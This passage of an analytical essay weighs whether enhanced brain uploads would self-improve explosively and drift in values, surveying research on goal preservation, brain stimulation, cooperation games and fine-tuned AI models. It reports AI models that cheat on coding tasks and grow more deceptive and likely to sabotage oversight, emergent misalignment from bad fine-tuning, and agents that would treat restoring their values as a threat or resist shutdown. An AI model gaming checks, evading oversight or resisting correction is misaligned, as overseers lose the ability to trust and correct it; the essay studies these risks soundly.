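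Computer chips are a more complicated example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but Thorstad cites the finding that each doubling took eighteen times as much research by the end of that period as at the start. Later doublings also added far more transistors, however, and the number per chip grew about three millionfold. If research output had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, these figures would imply a k of about 1.8, which is still explosive.

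The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that more transistors produce proportionately more research. Thorstad cites work by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. The case against a hardware-driven explosion therefore rests more on how little each increase in hardware improves performance than on the rising cost of chip research.

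Even a long run of accelerating growth can end. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the same kind of curve as the k = 2 case to historical world population figures. It predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed down instead.

The best reply is that an upload's easy improvements would all still be available, because a brain emulation would reach human level in one step, before anyone had tried to improve it as software. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* reasonably doubted that the same would be true of an AI project, which would probably have used every easy source of improvement, such as more hardware or more reading, before it reached human level. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of intelligence. Thorstad grants that the first improvements to emulations may come quickly, but sees no reason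 to think they would be large enough, or continue for long enough, to produce superintelligence.

A deeper uncertainty is whether intelligence has a simple underlying principle. Sotala suggests that it might be explained by a compact theory, like relativity, or might be a Swiss army knife of separate tricks. A compact theory might allow sudden large gains. If intelligence is a collection of tricks, an upload would have to improve them one by one, and improving its memory might do nothing for its judgement. Hanson thinks gradual progress is more likely. In a conversation with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016), he based his scepticism about sudden takeoffs partly on how complex the brain is likely to be and how complex systems usually improve.

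Ignorance about the brain should matter less once the first upload exists. An upload's operators could record every neuron, repeat the same moment with a single change, and compare the results. This would make it much easier to learn which parts of the brain do what, but they would still need slow tests of how an altered mind develops.

A burst of fairly quick gains followed by slower progress seems more likely than continued acceleration. The burst could still be dangerous. Sotala warned that arguments about sudden takeoffs distract from the danger of digital minds that develop over years or decades, since a later breakthrough in hardware or software could upset a seemingly stable balance.

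### What AI progress shows

AI provides the nearest real comparison. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling at a steady rate. The feedback model predicts this pattern when k is 1, but it could also occur without any feedback if companies kept spending exponentially more on chips and research. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory, which is more direct evidence of a feedback loop but does not show how the loop's strength changes as models improve.

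Even a precise value of k for AI might be a poor guide to brains. An AI model needs far fewer chips than an upload, and developers can check many of its answers automatically within hours. They can also keep extending AI by training larger models from scratch, whereas nobody could regrow a particular person with a larger brain and still have the same person.

AI could also help improve uploads by designing edits and analysing test results. But most of the effort would then come from outside the upload, and anyone else with an upload and access to similar AI could make the same improvements.

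## Arguments about whether enhancement would change an upload's values

Repeated enhancement would probably change an upload's values to some degree, because the same neurons, or models of them, support both a person's reasoning and her loyalties. It is much harder to say how far the change would go. An upload would have good reason to protect its values, but early on it would not know how. By the time it learned, it might be protecting values the original person would have rejected.

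Suppose a laboratory has uploaded a kind and sensible woman without any copying errors, and the upload now wants to become more intelligent.

### Values that nobody can write down

A laboratory enhancing an upload would have to know what the upload's values are to avoid changing them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They were concerned with how to program an AI to want what people want, but anyone editing an upload would face the same difficulty.

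A laboratory could compare an upload's answers to a few hundred moral dilemmas before and after each edit. That would catch major damage, but probably not a change that shows up only when the upload has real power over others.

Mistakes about values are also harder to notice than mistakes in reasoning. If an edit makes an upload worse at algebra, her proofs start to fail and she can reverse it. She would see no such failure after an edit that made her care slightly less about strangers, because she would judge the result by her new values, and by those she cares the right amount. The next edit then starts from the changed values, and nothing corrects them back to her original ones.

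An upload who remembers her past reactions might notice that her values have changed. She might recall crying over a famine that would now leave her unmoved, and she could ask a backup of herself what it thought. People sometimes notice that a bitter divorce or a brutal job has hardened them, and some of them mind. But noticing the change would help only if the upload still wanted to be the person she was before it.

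### Selecting for intelligence

Evolutionary search selects for values only if the test measures them. Suppose the laboratory alters a thousand copies and keeps the best researcher. If ability follows a bell curve, that copy will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average (a standard deviation measures how widely the copies vary). If the alterations affect kindness independently of ability, that copy is equally likely to be more or less kind than average. After nine rounds, the changes in kindness would typically add up to about three standard deviations in either direction.

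Even a slight negative correlation between the two traits would make this much worse. At −0.2, the winner would lose about 0.65 standard deviations of kindness per round, or nearly six over nine rounds. A negative correlation is plausible because a copy that cares less about its friends has more time for research. But the correlation could also be positive, since considerate people often make better colleagues. And if the alterations are mild, a standard deviation among the copies may be tiny compared with the differences between ordinary people.

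Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes an extreme case of selection for a single trait. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with all the materials it needed to replicate, moved some of the strands to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. The strands no longer had to make a protective coat or do anything except copy themselves, so the shortest, fastest-copying ones became the most common.

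Sotala worries that human values also depend on constraints that technology could remove, such as people's inability to rewrite their own desires. An upload could rewrite its own, and each small change might make the next more tempting. The comparison with RNA is limited, though, because nobody was trying to preserve the virus's other traits. A laboratory could reject any copy of an upload that scored as less kind on its tests.

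A laboratory could also leave long gaps between rounds of enhancement. A somewhat more intelligent upload might use the time to work out how to make the next round safer, or decide to stop searching blindly. The gaps would slow the work, however, and a laboratory with competitors might not wait.

### Small changes and murder-Gandhi

An upload could agree to every change and still become someone its original would have hated. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with Mahatma Gandhi, who is offered a million dollars to take a pill that will turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he does not want people to die and knows the pill would make him kill them.

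Gandhi is next offered a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by 1 per cent. This looks like a good bargain, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and the money could save lives. He might decide that he can safely take five of these pills and no more.

But after five pills Gandhi is only 95 per cent as pacifist as he was, and he doesn't see much wrong with dropping to 90 per cent. If every version of him is comfortable with becoming five points less pacifist, he will take all hundred pills for $100 million and end up with no objection to murder.

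One reply is that Gandhi could foresee this and refuse the first pill, or take five and commit himself to stopping there. Alexander suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. But after five pills, Gandhi would want to move the limit to 90 per cent. The plan works only if he can't persuade the friend to allow it, and an upload that had just become much more intelligent might be very good at persuasion.

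Unlike Gandhi, an upload can leave an unmodified copy of itself in charge. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about people enhanced with brain implants, proposes that an earlier version of a mind examine each modified one and be able to undo the change. The commenter adds that this works much better if the modified mind stays honest with its examiner.

It is hard to choose which version of an upload should check the enhanced versions for changed values. If each version checks only its immediate successor, the two will understand each other well, but the version checking at step 50 has itself been through 49 changes. The original has the right values to check against, but it may not understand the later versions. Using both checks would be better than using either alone, but would make progress much slower.

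### When old values lose their object

Learning can disturb values even without any edit to the brain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) considered an agent that defines its goal in terms of one model of the world and then adopts a better one. For example, an agent that understands temperature as the movement of atoms might want to keep a room at a certain temperature. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal refers to before it can pursue that goal.

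De Blanc proposed a partial solution in which a program searches for the translation between the old and new models that best preserves their structure, so that each can predict what the other predicts. In his test case, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then discovers that there are five. The best translation matches the old right-hand end to the new one, so the agent keeps its goal.

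The new middle position had no single counterpart, and the program split it almost evenly between the two old middle positions. If the agent had wanted to stand in one of those, it would have counted the new middle position as about half a success. De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it would take far too much computation for a large model of the world.

An upload could have trouble applying the goal "do not kill people". It would have to decide whether deleting a copy that has run for an hour counts as killing, and whether pausing someone for a century does. A much more intelligent mind might use concepts that include no simple equivalent of "a person", and it would then have to decide whether biological humans belong to whatever category replaces it.

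Ordinary experience suggests that people's values can survive changes in their basic concepts. People who learned that solid objects are mostly empty space still loved their children. De Blanc pointed out that humans, as well as AIs, go through crises when their basic concepts change, and suggested finding out how humans resolve them. An upload would inherit whatever ability people have to do this. But no human has yet had to revise as many basic concepts at once as an enhanced upload might, or had as much power to act on a strange conclusion.

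### Who would go first

The first uploads to enhance themselves would probably be unusually tolerant of risk, since they would have accepted a fatal scan and perhaps also the damaged copies that evolutionary search creates. They may be unwilling to delay an upgrade for a year to make sure it is safe.

In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) reported survey evidence that people who scored high on Machiavellianism, a calculating and self-interested personality trait, were more likely to approve of mind uploading. The link remained after the team controlled for participants' utilitarian moral views, which also predicted approval. They concluded that the results supported a worry among AI safety researchers that people with antisocial personalities would be especially likely to adopt the technology.

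Approving of uploading in a questionnaire is very different from volunteering for it, so this is weak evidence about who the first uploads would be. But two modest filters can have a large combined effect. If 2 per cent of people were dangerously ruthless and they were three times as likely as others to volunteer, about 6 per cent of volunteers would be ruthless. If ruthless volunteers were also three times as likely as other volunteers to accept the damaged copies, they would make up about 16 per cent of those who went ahead.

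Other filters could work in the opposite direction. Many of today's enthusiasts for uploading also worry about AI safety, and a laboratory could screen its candidates. It might also start with brains preserved years earlier, so nobody would have to choose death to go first.

### Why an upload would guard its values

The main argument that an upload's values would stay stable is that almost any agent has a reason to keep its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that nearly all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same ideas, he gave the example of an agent that loves books. The agent has a strong reason to prevent a malfunction or malicious suggestion from giving it the goal of burning books, because it would then spend the rest of its existence destroying what it now values.

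Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, and to state their goals clearly so that later versions could not misunderstand them.

Intelligence does not remove the motive to keep one's current goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a superintelligent AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and considers switching to preserving ecosystems. The AI judges the switch by which goal would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

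In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom called an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity" and listed several exceptions. An agent might change its goals to make a promise believable, because others care what its goals are, or because storing a complicated goal takes more resources than it is worth. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become more compassionate.

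Humans are also a partial exception to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals. Bostrom observed that people often seem happy to let their values drift. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake once it is born. An upload would start with this relaxed attitude, unlike a single-minded paperclip maximiser.

An upload would also have many goals, and these can conflict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, in a discussion of self-preservation, that what serves one of an agent's goals need not serve its goals taken together. This also applies to preserving a goal. Suppose that an upload's daughter is dying, and that an enhancement carrying a slight risk to the upload's compassion would probably let it find a cure. The upload wants to protect its compassion, but it also wants to save her. Chalmers described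 a larger version of this conflict, in which saving the world might require creating a powerful successor before anyone has time to get its values right.

An upload with a strong motive to preserve its values might still be unable to do so. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* describes a 2009 result by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. It can rewrite its goals only after proving that doing so would serve its present ones. Nobody could prove that an edit to a human brain would serve the person's present goals.

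An agent that makes mistakes may be much less stable than a perfectly rational one. Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to modify itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined four kinds of imperfection. They found that misalignment may grow exponentially if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action, but does not grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong values, has an inaccurate model of the world or discounts the future at the wrong rate.

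This could happen to a person. People often fail to choose the best action even by their own standards. Most bad decisions leave them largely unchanged, but a bad decision about their own brains can make them more likely to make another. The result concerns idealised agents, so it does not predict how fast an upload would deteriorate, but it undermines the idea that wanting to keep one's values is nearly enough to keep them.

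### Would an upload stay loyal to its original?

A more optimistic argument relies on ordinary human attachment. In 2025 a supporter of uploading defended "weak upload sufficiency", the claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about the person it came from. On this view, an emulation that came to control the world would protect that person and try to keep its enhanced successors from turning hostile, though it might fail. A stronger version holds that, for some people, the emulation's aims could match the original's almost perfectly.

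The argument that an upload would keep its original's values rests mainly on intuition, and its proponent made two large concessions. The first is that running the emulation thousands of times faster than everyone else might drive it insane. The second is that even a sane emulation would tend to drift from its original, so that values that once matched almost perfectly would eventually matter to it only a little, or perhaps less.

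The claim also fits the takeover scenario badly. A destructive scan leaves no living original to care about, and loyalty to one person would not protect eight billion others. The argument would have to show that an upload's concern for its friends and for strangers would last as long as its concern for itself.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that people can steer changes in their own values better than a company can steer changes in an AI's, because people can observe their own minds. If enhancement improves self-understanding along with other abilities, values should become more stable as intelligence rises. The essay also suggests that most traps for a self-modifying mind, such as addiction to pleasure, would debilitate the upload and so make it less of a threat.

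The essay acknowledges that enhancement, like copying errors, could remove a person's empathy while leaving their other abilities intact. It is also unclear whether enhancement would improve self-understanding. A laboratory selecting for success in engineering might get better engineers who understood their own motives no better than before.

The commenter who proposed the earlier version as examiner also warned that kindness itself might develop in a dangerous direction. Someone who cares about welfare in general, with no specific commitment to people who already exist, might conclude that the matter in those people's bodies would do more good as part of new and happier beings. The essay's author replied that killing people is not kind. Most kind people would probably agree today, but it is unclear whether they still would after many rounds of enhancement. The commenter thought the safest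 candidate would be someone with a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice and brought no reward.

### Would better reasoning improve its values?

Enhancement might change an upload's values for the better. David Hume held that reason does not determine what a person ultimately wants, so a mind of any intelligence could have any values. Chalmers contrasted this with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion should also make the resulting minds more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

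Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, developed a version of the optimistic view that does not depend on Kant. Nobody can specify a complex goal completely in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. A superintelligence would therefore have to learn what its goals are, and Petersen thought it would do this by adjusting its goals and beliefs until they were coherent.

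A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. For software that can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between a future self, a copy and a descendant, or between itself and the people whose aims led to its creation. Petersen argued that such an agent would end up reasoning about everybody's goals to settle its own, and that this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, because the argument depends on several claims all being true. If the six claims in his summary were independent, an average confidence of 82 per cent in each would give that figure.

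The argument may suit uploads better than the AI systems Petersen had in mind. He made an exception for a superintelligence with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, and no human has goals like that. An upload would also have experience of working out what it really wants, and having copies would make the boundary between itself and others less obvious.

But coherence does not always favour kindness. Petersen acknowledged the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. A more ordinary case is someone who believes in fairness but cares far more about her family than about strangers. She could remove the tension by caring more about strangers or by giving up on fairness, and coherence alone does not determine which.

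The standard reply to the optimists is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A mind could be very skilled in this sense and still lack whatever else it needs to recognise moral truths, if there are any.

The thesis is only about what is possible. It implies that greater intelligence would not necessarily repair damage to a person's values, but it gives no reason to expect that making a kind person more intelligent would make her cruel. Bostrom thought that an upload might keep some of its human motives even as a superintelligence, but warned that its values "could easily become corrupted" during uploading, operation or enhancement.

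### Telling growth from drift

An upload's earlier self might have endorsed some changes in her values as growth, so not every change would be drift. The later self's opinion does little to distinguish growth from drift, because people nearly always prefer their current values.

The earlier self is a better judge, but each Gandhi approves of the next one, so comparing consecutive versions would never reveal a problem. Only a comparison with the first Gandhi shows how far his values have moved. Real moral progress can also fail this test. A devout inquisitor might be horrified by a tolerant later version of himself, even if every step between them came from honest reflection.

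It would help to ask the earlier self about the process as well as the result. She might agree in advance to accept conclusions she reached by learning facts, hearing objections and having time to think, but not changes caused by an edit made for some other purpose. An upload could even restart a backup of its earlier self and explain its reasons. But a vastly more intelligent mind might persuade the backup of almost anything, so the backup's agreement would mean little unless someone could check that the explanation was honest.

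In practice, biological humans could live with an upload whose tastes, politics and friendships had all changed, as long as it still gave real weight to their interests.

### How the errors add up

To make the disagreement more exact, the table shows how much of the upload's original values would be left if each enhancement preserved a certain fraction of them and the upload never recovered what it lost.

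| Loss at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Always 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% at first, then a tenth smaller each time | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If an upload loses a constant fraction of its values at each enhancement, it will eventually lose nearly all of them, even if the fraction is very small. After enough steps, a careful upload that loses 0.1 per cent each time will have lost more than a careless one that loses 5 per cent at first and then halves its rate of loss at each step. The careless upload's total loss stays just under 10 per cent however many steps follow.

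The number of steps also affects how much of an upload's original values would survive. At a 2 per cent gain in ability per step, a tenfold gain takes about 116 steps, and losing 1 per cent of the remaining values at each step would leave 31 per cent of the original values. At a 10 per cent gain per step, it takes about 24 steps, and the same loss per step would leave 79 per cent. But larger changes would probably do more damage. If each of the 24 steps removed 5 per cent of the remaining values, only 29 per cent of the original values would be left.

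These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a scale for measuring values. An upload that kept 90 per cent of its values might keep everything that matters to other people, or it might lose its respect for their consent. Some changes would also cancel out, and a mind that had lost much of its original character might be eccentric but harmless.

Still, the table shows what each side needs to prove. The case for serious drift depends most on errors persisting and not shrinking quickly, because the upload cannot detect them or no longer wants to fix them. The case for stability depends most on the upload getting better at preserving its values early, before it has lost much of them and before it is powerful enough to do great harm.

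Selecting uploads for research ability seems likely to become possible before protecting their values does, because selection requires only a test of that ability, whereas protecting values requires understanding how a brain represents them. An upload could narrow the gap by stopping after a few rounds of enhancement to study itself, so a lot would depend on whether it was willing to wait.

### Locking in whatever is left

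Learning to prevent value drift would stop an upload from losing more of its values, but it would not restore those already lost. An agent is motivated to protect the goals it currently has, however it got them. If the upload had become indifferent to biological humans by the time it learned to prevent drift, it would protect that indifference as carefully as it would once have protected its compassion, and it would treat any attempt to restore its old values as a threat.

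The period between the first enhancement and the mastery of self-modification is therefore especially important. During this period, a bad change may still be reversible, because the upload is uncertain of itself and other people may be able to intervene. Afterwards, the upload could keep its mistakes indefinitely. Locking in values too early would cause a similar problem even without any drift. For example, a respectable merchant who was uploaded in 1700 with his values locked in might still defend slavery today.

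A backup of the original brain could make lock-in less dangerous by preserving a record of the values the upload started with. The upload would use that record only if it still cared about being faithful to the person it came from. This would be one of the goals about its own goals that Bostrom described. An upload that kept it could lose many of its other values and still want to restore them.

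## Evidence from altered brains, powerful people and retrained AI models

Nobody has enhanced an upload, so the nearest evidence about an enhanced upload's values comes from people with altered brains, ordinary differences in intelligence and power, and retrained AI models. Changing a brain can alter someone's character while leaving their intellect intact, though researchers disagree about how often this happens. More intelligent people cooperate better in some experiments, but mainly when cooperation benefits them.

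### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is probably the closest medical procedure to editing an upload. Surgeons place electrodes in a small structure deep in the brain, and an implanted device sends electrical pulses through them. In Parkinson's disease, doctors use it to reduce tremor and stiffness, and any change in character is a side effect. A laboratory editing an upload's memory would also be trying to change one function without disturbing the rest.

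Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. Their scores fell for persistence, the tendency to keep going when tired or frustrated (P = 0.006), and for self-transcendence, where a low score suggests a more self-centred outlook (P = 0.024). Relatives reported that the patients now thought less about consequences before acting (P = 0.027). Each P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed.

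These results are weaker than they look. The questionnaires have about 17 scales, counting the relatives' answers separately, so about one P value below 0.05 would be expected by chance. A standard correction for 17 tests would require a P value below 0.003, and none of the three results meets that threshold. There was also no comparison group, and the patients took less dopamine medication after surgery, which could itself have affected their behaviour.

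Still, the relatives reported a decline in the patients' forethought, while the patients reported none. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, highlights this mismatch. The relatives may have reported a decline because they were looking for changes after brain surgery, or they may have seen something the patients could not. If the relatives were right, an upload's report that it felt unchanged would be poor evidence that it was unchanged, and its operators should also ask people who knew the original.

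Interviews suggest that the changes vary widely. *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* reports that a few patients and caregivers described new impulsiveness, irritability or selfishness. Some of these changes faded within months and others lasted. The review *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* describes Thomson's interviews with 11 patients and 11 caregivers before surgery and nine months after. Some of them felt that stimulation had brought back the person the patient had been before the illness. The sample was small, and all the patients had private treatment in one region of Australia.

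Much of the dispute is about what causes these changes. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stresses that Parkinson's disease damages brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and self-control, so patients may change because of the disease or its drugs. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials among the field's general weaknesses. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* calls the ethical debate about personality "largely speculative" and says that in obsessive-compulsive disorder a change in personality may be part of getting better. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) notes that researchers do not share a definition of personality. There is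 therefore no reliable figure for how often stimulation changes someone's personality.

### Antidepressants and brain injury

Drugs provide better-controlled evidence, because doctors can give some patients a placebo. In a trial that Tony Tang and colleagues reported in 2009, 120 people with depression took paroxetine, 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. Paroxetine is an SSRI, an antidepressant that increases the action of the chemical messenger serotonin. Neuroticism fell 6.8 times as much in patients on the drug as in placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, and extraversion rose 3.5 times as much.

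The trial suggests that one chemical change can shift a person's temperament, and that the shift can be welcome. But the patients rated themselves, and all of them were ill when they started. Neuroticism and extraversion are also not values, so someone can become calmer and more outgoing but still care about the same people and causes.

Brain injury gives clearer examples of a person's character changing while their intellect stays mostly intact. People who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, behind the forehead and eyes, can leave scores on intelligence tests close to normal but make a person tactless, reckless or less troubled by guilt. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his head in 1848. His doctor described him afterwards as rude, impatient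 and unreliable. This is weak evidence because Gage was only one man and nobody formally tested him. He also later worked for years as a stagecoach driver.

Cases like these make it more plausible that a copying or editing error could weaken an upload's sympathy but leave its reasoning intact. They also suggest a limit to the danger, because patients with this kind of frontal damage tend to make poor long-term decisions and lose jobs, money and friends. An upload with the same problem would struggle to carry out a long-term plan to take over the world.

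### Intelligence and cooperation

Experiments with repeated games have tested whether more intelligent people treat others better. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave British university students a reasoning test and sorted many of them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups without telling them why (*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2019). Across all versions of the experiment, 792 students took part.

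In the main game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other 50. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40 per cent in the low-scoring ones. Much of the gap came from low scorers who betrayed a partner just after both had cooperated, which gained them two extra points immediately but lost them far more in later rounds. The two groups did not differ in games without this temptation.

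The high scorers were not noticeably kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were no more likely than the low scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one unusual session.

Players have more reason to cooperate when another round is more likely. Suppose each player either always defects or cooperates until betrayed. With a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, a match lasts four rounds on average, so two cooperators can expect 192 points each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 50 points in the first round and 25 in each later round, for an expected total of 125. Against a defector, a cooperator can expect 87 points, while another defector can expect 100. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected score if the chance that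 the partner is a cooperator is at least about 16 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of continuing, that threshold rises to about 38 per cent.

If the partner could not retaliate and had to keep cooperating, defecting would earn 50 points every round instead of 48. A selfish player should then always defect, and a more intelligent one would realise this sooner. An upload that no longer needed or feared people would be in that player's position, and the experiment gives no reason to think that intelligence alone would restrain it.

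The students could retaliate, and there was little sign of exploitation in sessions that mixed high and low scorers. High scorers cooperated more than low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups, and their earnings moved closer together. Cooperation was about 14 per cent lower in the separate low-scoring groups than in mixed sessions, but the separate high-scoring groups did not differ significantly from the mixed ones. The experiment's main weaknesses are its small stakes (about £20 per student) and narrow range of ability, since everyone was at university.

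Players behaved differently when they knew who had scored higher. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024) ran the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 100 students in Germany and showed some of them their own score and roughly what their partner had scored. Among students paired with a lower scorer, disclosure reduced the odds of opening with cooperation by almost 80 per cent, which is a fall of about 12.5 percentage points in probability. The effect grew with the gap between the scores. The lower scorers earned about 2.3 fewer points in the opening round, while the higher scorers made no significant gain.

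The higher scorers seem to have been wary rather than hostile. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that these students doubted whether a weaker player would understand the value of cooperating, and after the first round they often used more forgiving strategies. An enhanced upload might have similar doubts about ordinary people, with better reason. But the study had only 100 students, in six sessions, and the gaps between them were tiny compared with the gap that enhancement could create.

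Results from a second game suggest that the weaker side's willingness to resist can matter. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players earn something only if they settle on the same outcome, but each prefers a different one. With 170 students and fairly equal prizes, showing the scores raised the odds that the higher scorer would insist on their preferred outcome by about 32 per cent. When Lambrecht and colleagues made the prizes more unequal, in sessions with 160 students, this effect disappeared. The team suspects that the higher scorers expected the lower scorers to resist more.

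Research on prejudice also gives little support to the idea that intelligence makes people fair to everyone. In 2016 Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford analysed a representative survey of 5,914 Americans. People who scored lower on cognitive ability were more prejudiced against groups seen as liberal or unconventional, while people who scored higher were more prejudiced against groups seen as conservative or conventional. Overall, the two were about equally prejudiced. The survey used a short measure of ability and assessed each person only once, so it can't show what would happen to someone's prejudices if they became more intelligent.

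### Power and attention to others

An upload that kept its original values might still treat people differently once it had power over them. The best-known laboratory evidence concerns motor resonance, the slight activity in the movement areas of a person's brain when they watch someone else move. In *Power changes how the brain responds to others*, Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) asked one group to recall having power over someone, another being powerless, and a third something neutral. They then used magnetic pulses to measure how strongly the movement areas responded while participants watched actions such as a hand squeezing a rubber ball.

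Participants who had recalled having power showed less resonance than those who had recalled being powerless. Obhi said in an account of the experiment for the Rubin Museum that "the powerful people weren’t really mirroring". Powerlessness may explain part of the difference, since it could make people watch others more closely. A weaker response to seeing a ball squeezed also does not show that someone would ignore a person in pain.

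The evidence from later work is mixed. The editorial *How Do Motivational States Influence Motor Resonance?* describes a study of Instagram users by Farwaha and Obhi. Users who had fewer followers than accounts they followed showed more resonance than users who had more. That fits the original result, but the two studies share a researcher, and having many followers is a very mild form of power. The study was also correlational, so less attentive people may be more likely to gain large followings.

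The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that people who recall having power become less able to take another person's point of view. Experiments published in 2006 suggested this, but Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, tested it at 20 universities and online and found no clear effect. This casts some doubt on the idea that remembering power for a few minutes changes how people treat others. Many Labs 3 didn't test the effects of years of real power, which matter more for an upload.

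### Retrained AI models

AI developers can change a mind-like system, test it thoroughly and repeat the experiment hundreds of times, which brain researchers cannot do. They often use fine-tuning, in which a finished model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

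Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice about health, law and other subjects, using 44 test prompts. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised another model's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. But the damage is uneven across questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) note in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

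The likely mechanism may not apply to uploads. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona", and found that the bad training strengthened them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked similar patterns in four models to web text about villains and domination. A language model learns to continue text in the voice of almost any character, so a little training can bring out a different one. People have read about villains too, but an upload would be copied from someone who had spent a lifetime as one person.

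A closer parallel comes from models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Wang and colleagues found that these models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. A laboratory that selected uploads for impressive research results might also end up rewarding cheats.

Training on just 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, but somebody has to notice the problem first. When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment, even though the toxic pattern was already stronger.

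Good behaviour does not always generalise so readily. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation, but its rate of misbehaviour on similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations about users' own dilemmas worked as well on these tests and better on a broader one. By contrast, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training on stories of well-behaved AIs had little consistent effect in realistic situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues showed that identical fine-tuning can produce different values in a model, depending on the documents it was trained on earlier. If brains are similar, an edit that was safe for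 one upload might not be safe for another.

### What carries over to an upload

Nearly all this evidence bears on whether an enhanced mind would stop caring about biological humans. The work on brains and retrained models makes it more credible that enhancement could accidentally damage a mind's values, but gives no usable estimate of how likely that is. The games and the power experiments also touch on whether an upload would have a reason to act against people. None of the studies shows whether anyone could make an upload, whether its intelligence would grow out of control, or whether it could defeat its opponents.

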